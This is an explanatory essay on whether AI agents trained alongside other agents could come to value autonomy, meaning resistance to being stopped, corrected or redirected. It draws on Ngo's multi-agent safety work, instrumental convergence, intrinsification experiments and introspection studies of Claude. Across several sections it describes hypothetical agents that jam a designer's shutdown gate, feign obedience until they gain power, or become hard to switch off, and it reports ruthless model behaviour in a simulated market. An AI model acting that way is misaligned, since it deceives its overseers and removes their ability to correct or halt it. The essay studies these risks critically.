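# Would an AI trained among other agents come to seek autonomy?

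## What it means for an AI to seek autonomy, and what multi-agent training is

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, a system seeks autonomy when it acts to reduce others' ability to stop, correct or redirect it. Researchers disagree about whether and why capable systems would come to do this. Some expect it of systems that learn by competing and cooperating with other AI agents. They argue that such training rewards an agent for keeping track of itself and preventing others from interfering with it, and that this habit may develop into a desire for autonomy. Others think that almost any capable system with a goal would find autonomy useful, whether or not it trained with other agents. Sceptics answer that a system can be very capable without having a goal of this kind.

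In this debate, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a figure in a simulated world or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) with access to a computer. Saying that an agent "wants" something means only that it steers towards that thing, whether or not it feels anything.

### Rewards, policies and goals

In a simple case, a single agent moves around a simulated field where food grows. Its designers want it to gather food, so they write a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, which gives the agent one point for each item it picks up. The agent starts with a mostly random policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the policy to make the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Eventually the agent walks straight to the food.

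The reward function scores the agent from outside and need not match what the agent comes to want. If all the food in the field is red, training there could produce an agent that values food, one that values red things, or one that values piling up anything it can. Their scores would be nearly the same, and the designers would learn of the difference only after moving them to a field with green food or a heap of useless stones.

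Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, draws this distinction between what training selects an agent to do well and the agent's own goals. Insects, for example, evolved the instincts that keep a complex colony running, but no insect needs to understand the colony. An agent might likewise have a finely tuned policy without having any real goals. Ngo looks for a cluster of abilities in a goal-directed agent: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it, considers many possible plans, chooses among them by their outcomes, gives weight to distant and long-term effects, is unified in carrying out one plan, and adapts the plan when circumstances change. Each ability comes in degrees, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point.

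Suppose the agent in the field does value food for its own sake, which makes food its terminal goal. If birds steal the food and a fence keeps them off, the agent will also want a fence, but only as an instrumental goal, one that helps it achieve another goal. Once the birds are gone, it has no reason to keep building. An agent that had come to value fences for their own sake would keep building anyway. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them while the birds were still there.

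### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers often call a system autonomous when it works without help. An agent that forages for a week with nobody correcting its route is autonomous in this sense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the company that makes Claude, reports that newer models work without help for longer stretches, partly because they more often get past obstacles on their own.

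The other sense is freedom from others' control. If the field has a gate through which the designers can enter to pause the agent or give it other work, the agent that forages alone for a week may still stop as soon as the gate opens. It has a lot of autonomy in the engineer's sense but doesn't seek autonomy in the sense at issue in this debate. A clumsy agent that needs constant rescue but jams the gate whenever it can does seek autonomy in that second sense, though it has little in the first. It lacks what researchers call corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, redirection or shutdown by those in charge.

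One kind of autonomy could lead to the other. An agent that is good at getting past obstacles could come to treat a supervisor as one more obstacle, and Anthropic warns that agents sometimes take an instruction literally and pursue it at the expense of what the person who gave it cares about more broadly. Whether one kind does lead to the other is an empirical question, and working unsupervised for a long time is not evidence that an agent wants to be free of supervision.

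An agent can also become autonomous without having wanted autonomy. Ngo distinguishes three ways AI systems might gain power over people: by pursuing it as a means to other goals, by pursuing it for its own sake, or by getting it without aiming for it. The same distinction applies to autonomy.

An agent that wants autonomy as a means jams the gate because it can't gather food while paused. It would have no reason to do so if the designers promised to fill its store during every pause and it believed them. An agent that wants autonomy for its own sake would jam the gate even then. It might have developed this desire because agents that let others interfere with them did badly in training, while those averse to interference did well. An agent could also gain autonomy without wanting it. The designers might find it reliable, get busy with other things and stop using the gate, or the agent might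 happen to learn a route that never passes near it. Ngo gives the example of a program that accumulates power by trading shares very well, without understanding how its trades affect society.

Ngo, following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, calls an agent "influence-seeking" if it pursues power either as a means or for its own sake. Here, "autonomy-seeking" likewise covers both motives, but not freedom that an agent gains by accident. In practice these cases are hard to separate, because a jammed gate looks much the same whatever the reason. Ngo sees the same difficulty in people. Evolution seems to have given humans a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much they pursue it because they have worked out that it would be useful.

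### How agents train one another

To acquire broad skills, an agent needs tasks that get harder as it improves. Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) calls such a sequence of training data or environments a curriculum, and suggests that writing one good enough to produce human-level general intelligence may be very difficult. Self-play is a way to create a curriculum automatically. A program plays a game against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does and the game stays at about the right level of difficulty. This has worked very well for Go and other zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

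In 2019 Joel Leibo and colleagues extended the idea to more agents and richer environments. They used the term autocurriculum for a sequence of ever harder challenges that agents create for one another by improving. Adding a second agent to the field is enough to start one, even if the reward is still one point per item of food. At first both agents wander. Then one learns to reach the richest patch early, and the other's score drops. The learning algorithm now favours any change that helps the loser recover, such as setting out sooner, following its rival or standing in the rival's path. Whichever change works becomes a new problem for the first agent. With a third agent present, two can share a patch and keep the other out, so communicating and forming alliances can now raise an agent's score. The designers did not plan any of these problems or write them into the reward function.

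Ngo argues in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021) that autocurricula played a crucial part in training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks.) Ngo's other reason for taking the method seriously is human history, in which competition gave our ancestors problems of roughly the right difficulty and the usefulness of cooperation led to language.

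Multi-agent training is the broader term for any training in which an agent's success depends on other agents that learn or act in its environment, whether they are rivals or colleagues. Ngo predicts in *Multi-agent safety* that the reward function will not directly encourage the most intelligent behaviour of agents trained this way. Agents competing for virtual food, for example, might work out the physics of their world or invent new ways to communicate, and those skills would interest us far more than how much food they collect. He expects the same pressures to shape the agents' motives too. He also notes that much of his argument applies to a single agent in a complex environment, which could pose the challenges that rivals otherwise would, so other agents may be one source of this pressure among several.

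Training among other agents is also different from deployment among them. A company can train a model alone and then run thousands of copies side by side. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* separates four claims about training from four about deployment, though Ngo adds that he does not believe all eight as stated. In a 2022 interview, Daniel Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he put even less weight on the number of systems, saying that having many AGIs makes matters harder but that most of the problem lies in the single system.

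### What laboratories are known to do

Until recently, most teams of language-model agents coordinated by following written instructions. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several copies of Claude investigate a question together. Anthropic's engineers used the prompt to assign roles, with one agent for searching and another for citations, and to set how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected such systems to be replaced by models that learn to coordinate, because laboratories had computing power available for the training and an agent in the middle of a task can judge better than a prompt writer how many helpers it needs.

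Laboratories have since begun to do this, mainly through subagent training. A subagent is an AI agent that receives its task from another AI agent, the orchestrator. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct such teams, describes an orchestrator that plans the work, creates subagents as it goes and combines their results. The orchestrator gives each subagent a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and its own brief, and several subagents can work at once.

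The Chinese company Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model by reinforcement learning, which means scoring what the orchestrator did and adjusting its policy accordingly. The scoring penalises an orchestrator that only appears to divide the work. Moonshot reports teams of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. A survey from May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found no other industrial system in its pool whose makers had explicitly disclosed such training. It counted OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both let agents work in parallel, as evidence of how companies deploy agents, not of how they train them. In August, OpenAI disclosed in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through a collaboration tool, which a model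 can use to launch a few subagents and delegate work to them.

Subagents are in a very different position from two foragers fighting over a patch, because they share a task and have a superior. Anthropic found in its experiments that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output. They have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank. Subagent training mostly gives a model practice at the easier, tool-like kind of cooperation.

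In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a review of the field, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation writes that public information shows only subagent training, and he treats competitive training as something that may follow. His example of competitive training is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which models run rival vending businesses. Laboratories are known to use it as a test.

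However, according to a note in the same article, Anthropic attributed Claude's ruthless behaviour in that market to training in business and in resisting adversarial agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic included this training in Claude Opus 4.7 but left it out of Opus 4.8 after linking it to misbehaviour. At least one laboratory has therefore trained a model to resist hostile agents, but Anderson does not say whether those agents were also learning, which an autocurriculum requires. As far as the public record shows, the populations of agents in rich simulated worlds that Ngo had in mind in 2020 remain a proposal.

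### Acquiring a goal and deriving one

The best-known argument that AI systems will seek power does not involve other agents in training. It rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals" (meaning terminal goals) and situations. This wording is quoted in David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a critique of how others have used the thesis. The usual examples of such things are survival and resources, and freedom from interference is another.

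In the third footnote to *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo distinguishes his argument from Bostrom's. He writes that Bostrom's applies to an agent "which already has some goals", whereas his own concerns how training gives an agent its goals. In the field example, Bostrom's thesis concerns whether a jammed gate would help an agent that already wants food get more of it. Ngo's argument concerns why training led the agent to want food rather than control of the field or victory over its neighbour.

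Both arguments can be right about the same agent. It may come to want food during training and later work out that the gate threatens its supply. But testing the two arguments requires different evidence. Giving a trained model a task and watching whether it resists shutdown tests whether a system with a goal treats its own continuation as useful, but reveals little about where the goal came from. To learn that, researchers would have to train similar agents alongside different groups of agents and compare what they pursue.

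The remedies differ too. Designers can try to make a derived goal useless to the agent, for instance by making sure that it loses nothing it values when it is paused. That will not help if the agent values its freedom for its own sake, and designers then have to change the training.

The expectation that an AI trained among other agents will come to seek autonomy can now be set out as a chain:

1. Developers train an agent among others whose behaviour affects how well it does, and this company shapes it in ways that solitary tasks would not.
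2. Under that pressure the agent learns self-monitoring: it tracks its own states, actions and errors, and uses the information to steer what it does.
3. The agent comes to have a goal that favours autonomy, either because it values freedom from control in itself or because freedom helps with something else that it values.
4. When it gets the chance, the agent acts on that goal and makes itself harder to stop, correct or redirect.

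The chain can break at any link. An agent may learn little from training with others beyond how to pass on messages. If it learns to notice its own mistakes, it may use the skill only to follow instructions more exactly, and never form a view about who should be giving them. An agent that wants autonomy may still leave the gate alone, because it sees no way to jam it or because it cares more about something that jamming it would spoil. An agent could also skip the early links. On Bostrom's thesis, one that trained alone and has an ordinary goal could reason its way to wanting autonomy.

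## The case that competition among agents makes autonomy a goal in itself

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* is the main basis for the argument that training among rivals can lead an agent to value autonomy for its own sake. It discusses motives in general and doesn't mention autonomy by name.

### How training could fix the wrong motive

Ngo argues that a researcher would find it hard to recognise when an agent invents a new way to communicate, and harder still to score it, whereas counting food is easy. Ngo therefore predicts that researchers will choose reward functions that matter little in themselves but lead to high-level competition and cooperation. Training can then strengthen motives that nobody wrote into the reward function.

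Designers could add a second rule that penalises bad behaviour, but Ngo doubts they would know what to penalise. The simulated world exists only to build general skills, and its tasks may not correspond to anything people want done in the real world. An agent that takes a rival's virtual food harms nobody, and banning this might remove the competition the designers were relying on.

Some motives, such as a taste for digging in a world with a little buried food, help only now and then. Others help in almost every situation, so training reinforces them almost all the time. Ngo calls motives that become deeply established in this way "core motivations", and expects them to include gathering resources and building coalitions.

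He then compares retraining such an agent for real work with the way humans learn modern jobs. Over a very long period, evolution gave our ancestors general skills such as abstraction, long-term memory and an understanding of other minds. It selected directly for almost none of today's jobs, yet a person can learn one in a few years. An agent with the right general skills should likewise need only a little further training, known as fine-tuning, and therefore little human supervision. But Ngo thinks that a small amount of fine-tuning is unlikely to change core motivations reliably, for roughly the same reasons that human biological drives are hard to change.

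Ngo gives the example of an agent that came to value amassing resources because doing so was reliably rewarded in early training. A company then fine-tunes it to be a chief executive, a job in which it should not amass resources for itself. The agent could lose its desire for resources, or it could keep the desire and realise that the best way to satisfy it in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. In both cases, the company would see an agent that behaves like a good chief executive. Ngo considers feigned obedience more likely because it takes only one more inference, while removing the desire means undoing a goal that training had reinforced throughout a very long earlier phase.

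Counting inferences is a rough guide to what a learning algorithm will do. Fine-tuning makes whichever change most readily improves the score, and Ngo doesn't measure which change that is. Unlike the honest executive, the dishonest one must also know that others are judging it, expect a better opportunity later and plan for the time in between. The example therefore applies to a capable planner with long-term aims. It also assumes that such planners arise through multi-agent training, which Ngo describes only as fairly plausible.

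### From hoarding to resisting control

Extending the argument from resources and coalitions to autonomy requires more premises. The training world must contain agents that can block, rob, trap or redirect the learner, and their interference must usually lower its score. The learner must also be able to resist them successfully at least some of the time, because otherwise training has no successful resistance to strengthen.

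For competition to make autonomy a goal in itself, the agent must also come to treat many kinds of interference as the same thing. It could instead learn to chase thieves off its patch and, separately, to avoid traps, without acquiring any general attitude towards control. Any attitude it does acquire must also extend to people. A perceptive agent could learn to distinguish rivals, who interfere because they want the food, from a designer who pauses it for other reasons.

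Ngo's two examples of core motivations, hoarding and forming coalitions, also differ in how well they support a drive for autonomy. Hoarding fits with resisting interference, since most interference in a competitive world threatens the hoard. But a coalition works only if its members accept some control, such as waiting their turn or following another member's plan, so an agent that succeeded through coalitions might have learned when to take direction.

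### Why a means can become an end

Even if all these premises hold, the agent might resist interference only to protect its food. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term intrinsification for the process by which something wanted as a means becomes wanted for its own sake. It calls this feasible in AI agents, provided they keep adapting to their environment after training.

Research on simple learning agents suggests why an AI might come to seek autonomy for its own sake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separated an agent's fitness from its reward, which usually go together. They measured fitness by how often the agent ate, and used a different function to determine what the agent found rewarding and so what it learned to pursue. They then searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness.

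In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the corners. A closed box could hold food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 inner functions. The best one gave its highest rewards for eating. It also penalized hunger less beside a newly opened box (−0.01) than at any other time (−0.05). Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they had already learned the way to both boxes, and over their whole lives they ate more than agents rewarded only for eating. Some other inner functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

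The best agents therefore valued a means to food directly. But the agents had no rivals, and none changed its own values while it lived. The researchers selected from thousands of candidates, much as evolution might over generations. Their result supports the idea that selecting among goals will favour some that attach value to means. It doesn't show whether training a single policy does the same.

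Agents gain from valuing means because they are limited. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed this with a simulated bird that looked for a worm at the ends of three corridors. Each time the bird ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching the worm could require planning eight steps ahead. A bird that planned fewer steps and cared only about worms had nothing to guide it when the worm was far away. When the researchers also rewarded it for actions it hadn't tried recently, it searched the corridors systematically. In some cases it then did as well as a bird that cared only about worms but planned two steps further ahead.

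Once the bird could plan eight steps, the extra taste brought no benefit. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the less limited an agent is, the less it gains from having goals that differ from its designer's. If they are right, there is less reason to expect the most capable systems to value autonomy for its own sake. A good enough planner could want only food and work out, when needed, how much its freedom would help it get food.

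One reply is that no agent can foresee every consequence in a large world with many other agents. Another is that an agent may form values before it develops foresight. Animals fled from predators long before any of them could reason about death. An artificial agent might likewise acquire an aversion to interference early in training, when it plans badly, and keep it after learning to plan well. Training would then remove the aversion only if the aversion began to lower the agent's score.

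### A worked example

Suppose an agent gathering food in the field collects 10 items on a day when no rival disturbs it and 4 on a day when one does. Rivals come on half of days, so the agent averages (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 4) = 7 items a day. Each evening it can build a barrier, which takes the time it would need to gather one item and cuts the chance of a disturbance the next day to 10 per cent. If it builds a barrier every evening, it averages (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 4) − 1 = 8.4 items a day.

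An agent that wants only food will build the barrier if it thinks about tomorrow, but never if it thinks only about today, because building means giving up one item of food and getting nothing back that day. But if a short-sighted agent also values the sight of a standing barrier more than one item of food, it will build every evening and do as well as a far-sighted one.

The designers then move the agents to a field with a gate. Each morning an agent can give up one item to shut the gate and gather 10 undisturbed, for a net gain of 9. If it leaves the gate open, the designers pause it for the day and put 12 items in its store. Every agent knows this, and those that value barriers regard a shut gate as a barrier.

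| Agent | Average food per day in training | What it does at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wants food, thinks only about today | 7 | Leaves it open (12 against 9) |
| Wants food, thinks ahead | 8.4 | Leaves it open (12 against 9) |
| Thinks only about today, values a barrier at 2 items | 8.4 | Leaves it open (12 against 11) |
| Thinks only about today, values a barrier at 5 items | 8.4 | Shuts it (14 against 12) |

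The last agent gives up three items of food a day to keep the designers out. Its training score matches those of the two agents above it in the table, so the designers could not have identified it by score. The first field rewarded any agent that valued a barrier at more than one item. An agent shuts the gate only if it values a barrier at more than three, and nothing in the first field pushed that value above or below three. Competition could therefore produce a real but weak desire for freedom, which a modest incentive would outweigh.

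An experiment with an ordinary learning algorithm had a similar outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes work by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, even though most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

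The agent acquired its attachment to keys during training, which is closer to how AI systems learn than a search through 54,000 inner functions. But it may have learned only a habit of picking up keys when it saw them. Freedom from control is also a more abstract thing to become attached to than a key. This agent had no rivals either, so competition is evidently not needed to turn a means into something like an end. In Ngo's argument, competition helps determine which means are useful often enough for this to happen.

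### Selection after training

Selection could also favour autonomy among finished AI systems, whether or not training had given them a desire for it. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that natural selection requires: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy what succeeds.

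Suppose a firm runs two equally useful systems. It can switch off the first at any time. The second handles so many of its orders and payments that switching it off would stop work for a week. When the firm next cuts costs, it is more likely to drop the first system. If many firms make the same choice, systems that are hard to switch off will become more common, and developers will build the next generation from them. Competition also pushes firms to give their systems more autonomy, because a firm that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

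This kind of selection can happen without a system wanting anything. The second system became hard to remove because of how the firm used it, and it may never have acted to bring that about. Selection would favour autonomy as a terminal goal only if systems with that goal were harder to remove than others and passed the goal on to their successors.

People also do much of the selecting, and they can select for obedience. Dogs descend from wolves, and generations of breeders favoured the animals that accepted direction. A company with an unruly system has a similar reason to replace it with a more compliant one. The company is less likely to replace a system that only appears compliant, or one that causes trouble mostly for other people.

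### The comparison with human evolution

Ngo suggests in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that competition with one another may have led humans to develop deception, manipulation and a hunger for power. A reader commented that honesty had arisen in the same way. Another replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited from penalizing lying, and that no such pressure would act on a single AI learning among humans. The first reader thought that training many agents together might create that pressure. Human evolution shows that life among rivals and partners can produce a desire for power. It also produced honesty and loyalty, so it gives little guidance on which motives would dominate in a different population.

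The comparison is also weak on how long motives last. Genes carry the instructions for building human drives, and what people learn does not rewrite those instructions, so children are born with hunger and fear whatever their parents learned. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the inner function also stayed the same throughout an agent's life.

A neural network has no such protected copy. It stores early and later learning in the same adjustable numbers, so fine-tuning can directly alter an old motive. Fine-tuning might still leave the motive unchanged if a would-be hoarder acts like a good chief executive, because there would be no bad behaviour to correct. But that argument depends on the agent's ability to deceive, and the durability of human drives adds little support for it.

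### Models that begin by predicting text

Ngo's argument assumes that the long first phase of training takes place among other agents. Today's language models spend that phase learning to predict text, without competing against other agents. In 2020, Ngo thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came closer than any other system to the long general training and brief fine-tuning he envisioned, but he wasn't sure it was useful yet to describe GPT-3 as having motivations.

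By 2022 Ngo and colleagues were making a related case that didn't involve competition between agents. They argue that a model that first learns to predict text, and then learns from human ratings of its behaviour, could come to plan towards goals its designers did not intend and pursue them by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. They call it an important open question how far existing models of this type plan towards goals of their own, and advise caution in reasoning about things nobody has yet clearly observed or formalised.

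If the longest and earliest phase of training shapes core motivations, as Ngo argued in 2020, then a language model's core motivations should come mostly from text. Competitive training would come later, like the chief executive's job in his example, and might change those motivations only slightly. The argument would regain its force if laboratories made the competitive phase much longer or began it much earlier.

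A model could also learn about autonomy from text, which is full of people who resent control and value their independence. A model that learns to write like them may or may not want what they want. This influence would come from human writing, not from competing with other agents in training.

### Whether obedience could be only a means

Ngo hopes to prevent bad core motivations by training agents to obey human instructions during the long first phase. A reader of *Multi-agent safety* used the example of the chief executive to argue against this proposal. If the agents already wanted to survive and acquire resources, they might learn to follow instructions only as a means to those ends. By Ngo's own reasoning, agents should find it easier to infer that obedience serves their existing goals than to acquire a new fundamental goal. Another reader imagined agents that obey because they want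 to live and know that disobedience means death. They would have no reason to keep obeying outside the simulation, where that threat no longer exists.

Ngo replied that the timing could make a large difference. Training to follow instructions might begin 20 per cent of the way through all training, whereas training for the chief executive's job might begin 99 per cent of the way through. He thought 99 per cent was probably too low, because the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than one per cent of the time since the first mammals. He added that designers can write instructions that go directly against whatever the agents already want, which is much harder within a chief executive's ordinary work. He still agreed that the objection was a concern, and in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* he called his ideas about selecting for obedience tentative.

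His reply also limits the original argument. If obedience can become a core motivation when training starts early enough, the process Ngo describes has no special tendency to produce a desire for autonomy. It strengthens whatever is rewarded early and in most situations. That might be resistance to interference in a world where other agents steal, or cooperation in a world where agents eat only if they follow instructions.

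Instructions meant to counter an agent's motives would also have to target the right motives. For example, designers might tell the agent to gather food on some days and scatter it on others, so that it does not become attached to food. But it would do both jobs better if nobody interfered, so a desire to be free of interference would survive the training and might grow stronger. To counter that desire, the designers would have to reward the agent for stopping halfway through a task or handing its work over to someone else.

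## The case that social training builds self-monitoring, and self-monitoring a wish for autonomy

Ngo argues that training among rivals favours motives that are useful in many situations. An agent could acquire these motives without knowing anything about itself, but another argument for the same conclusion depends on self-knowledge. An agent among others has to predict them, and because they react to what it does, it also needs a model of itself, which it then uses to guide its behaviour. Once it can recognise its own goals and how others influence it, it comes to prefer directing itself.

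None of the researchers discussed below defends this whole argument. Psychologists and computer scientists defend the early steps, mostly without interest in whether AI systems will resist control. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig defends something close to the last step, but he doesn't rely on social training. The argument therefore combines ideas developed for other purposes, and it can fail where one idea is supposed to lead to the next.

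### Predicting others by way of oneself

Suppose a forager and its neighbour are near two patches, one with 10 items of food and one with 6. If both go to the same patch, they split the food. The neighbour will go to the small patch if it expects the forager at the large one, since 6 is more than half of 10, and to the large patch if it expects the forager at the small one. The forager can't predict its neighbour without some idea of what the neighbour expects it to do, and those expectations depend on the forager's own habits. If the forager keeps track of its habits, it will predict its neighbour better.

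A record of one's habits is a modest kind of self-model, and an agent might manage without even that, because training strengthens whatever predicts well enough. The agent could learn that the neighbour usually picks the small patch after mornings like the last three, without registering that its own visits to the large patch were the reason.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a more explicit method, called Self Other-Modeling. Each agent has a neural network that takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each possible move. To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts its guess about the other player's goal until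 the move that player actually made looks more likely. In symbols, it searches for the goal *g* that maximises log π(*a* | *s*, *g*, *h*), where π is its own policy, *a* is the other player's move, *s* is the game from that player's position and *h* is the agent's own goal.

The last term contains a little self-modelling. Neither player can see the other's goal, but the agent uses its real goal to represent what the other player thinks it wants, as though the other player had guessed correctly.

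The researchers tested the method in three games. In one, two partners collected coins of three colours on a grid. Each partner had its own colour, and both lost points for coins of the third. Agents using the method picked up clearly more of their partner's coins than of the unwanted ones. Agents of three other designs picked up as many unwanted coins as partner's coins, even though two of those designs could predict the partner's next move about half the time. In a second game, two players competed for ingredients that were enough for only one recipe, and agents using the method won 75 to 80 per cent of games against the same three designs. Their advantage was smaller in the third game, where one player had to hold a door open for the other. In that game, an agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to learn anything about its partner.

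An agent's own policy seems to be a good first guide to how similar agents will behave. But Raileanu and colleagues designed their agent to use its policy this way, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would learn to do so from competition or cooperation alone. The method also assumes that the other player is like the agent, and the researchers leave cases where it isn't to future work. An AI system that deals mainly with people, or with very different AI systems, would learn less about them by consulting its own policy.

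The agents also used their own policies to learn about others, but the argument depends on agents learning about themselves. A network can run its own policy from another agent's position without keeping track of its own mistakes.

### From conversation to self-control

In *How we know our own minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own attitudes by applying mindreading to themselves. Mindreading is psychologists' term for the faculty people use to work out what others believe and want. Carruthers defends this account against three others: that mindreading and self-knowledge depend on separate systems, that they depend on one system with two kinds of access, and that self-knowledge comes first and mindreading builds on it.

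If an AI's self-knowledge worked this way, training it to understand its rivals would also improve its understanding of itself. But Carruthers's theory concerns which faculty produces self-knowledge, and a creature could be born with that faculty, or a designer could install it, without social life having built it. *Carruthers' marvelous magical mindreading machine* (2009), a commentary published with the article, objects that his mechanistic picture neglects the social relationships in which people come to understand one another.

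*Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) gives social life a larger role. Heyes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of metacognition, the ability to represent, monitor and control one's own thinking. One kind is automatic, and the other is explicit, meaning that a person can report it. A skilled typist who hits the wrong key automatically slows down by a fraction of a second on the next one, but needs explicit metacognition to say "I made a mistake." Heyes and colleagues treat the explicit kind as conscious, but the argument about AI requires only that an AI can monitor its own thinking and report on it.

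"Knowing Ourselves Together: The Cultural Origins of Metacognition" proposes that people learn explicit metacognition largely from one another. Learners have to tell feelings about thinking apart from other feelings. For example, a coach might explain to a nervous athlete that she is feeling excited, not unprepared. Learners also have to find out what feelings about thinking mean, since a question that seems easy may be a trick. Finally, they need shared ways of expressing confidence, so that "I'm sure" means roughly the same to speaker and listener.

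Heyes and colleagues' best evidence comes from teaching. Pupils whose teachers trained them to set goals and question themselves learned more from texts and in mathematics. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, people received feedback on their confidence in a perceptual task, and their confidence became better calibrated in a memory task too, so they had apparently learned a general skill. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that cultures have shaped metacognition over generations by passing on the versions that work. Heyes and colleagues knew of no research comparing how accurately people in different cultures judge their own performance, and no twin study had measured how much genes affect that accuracy.

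Conversation may also make up for poor access to one's own mind. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, reports that people's accounts of their own intentions can be very inaccurate. But Frith also reports that people detect faint signals more accurately when they discuss what they saw with one another, even when nobody tells them whether they were right.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described how a person could come to have such exchanges with herself. A caretaker helps a child with a puzzle by directing her attention and suggesting the next step. Later the child gives herself the same advice aloud. The speech becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent. *The SocialAI School* (2023), which offers tools for research on socially capable agents, uses Vygotsky's term "internalisation" for this shift from an exchange between people to a process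 within one person.

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) want to build agents that set their own goals ("autotelic" agents) and develop in the same way. Such an agent would receive descriptions, corrections and plans from people, learn to produce similar language, and then use it as guidance when nobody is there. They found partial examples in existing systems. Some agents describe what they have just done and learn from the description, while others break a task into steps written in ordinary language. An agent called IMAGINE invents new goals by recombining descriptions of goals it has met before, which leads it to explore more widely and cope better with unfamiliar instructions.

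This is a research proposal supported by early examples, and Colas and colleagues say that only a few systems produce their own inner language. IMAGINE does generate goals, as the argument about autonomy requires, but its designers built in the machinery to do so, and its invented goals keep the categories and biases of the people who described things to it. In Vygotsky's account, the child also internalises a caretaker's guidance. The child's self-control lets her keep to a plan when no adult is watching, but the plan may well be the adult's. An agent that internalised its designers' instructions could work alone for much longer without any greater wish to escape those instructions.

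### Self-monitoring without company

Self-monitoring is also useful to a solitary agent. A forager whose eyesight fails at dusk will gather more food if it notices that it has begun to confuse fruit with leaves. A robot arm that detects its grip slipping can tighten it. Programmers have written logic systems that search their stored beliefs for a statement and its negation, and record any such contradiction.

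Evidence from animals and infants supports the same conclusion. Heyes and colleagues accept that human infants may inherit a basic capacity for automatic metacognition, and that trial-and-error learning may explain metacognition in other animals. In rodents and monkeys, researchers have switched off parts of the prefrontal cortex and changed how well the animals' confidence tracked their performance, without changing the performance. The animals therefore have a process for judging their decisions that is separate from the one that makes them, though it may be automatic.

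In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) propose one metacognitive system for control within a single agent and another for sharing information between agents, which could reconcile the two views. If they are right, solitary tasks could produce an agent that adjusts for its own errors, and social training would add the ability to tell others about them. This ability could help the designers as much as the agent, because an agent that can report its own uncertainty is easier to supervise.

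### Whether language models notice their own states

A language model's answers about its inner life are weak evidence, since it was trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal state of Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether their reports changed with it.

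He first recorded the activity inside a model just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread". He then subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. Next, he told the model that researchers might plant a thought in its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the bread pattern to its activity as it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said yes before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly.

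Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when he planted the pattern at the most effective depth and strength. In 100 trials without a planted pattern, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought. To check whether the patterns simply made the model say yes, Lindsey also planted them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes any more often.

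Self-monitoring also involves using what one notices, and another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing this. He forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, again "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when he had also planted the bread pattern in its activity before the forced answer. The model apparently used a trace of its earlier state to decide whether an output was intended.

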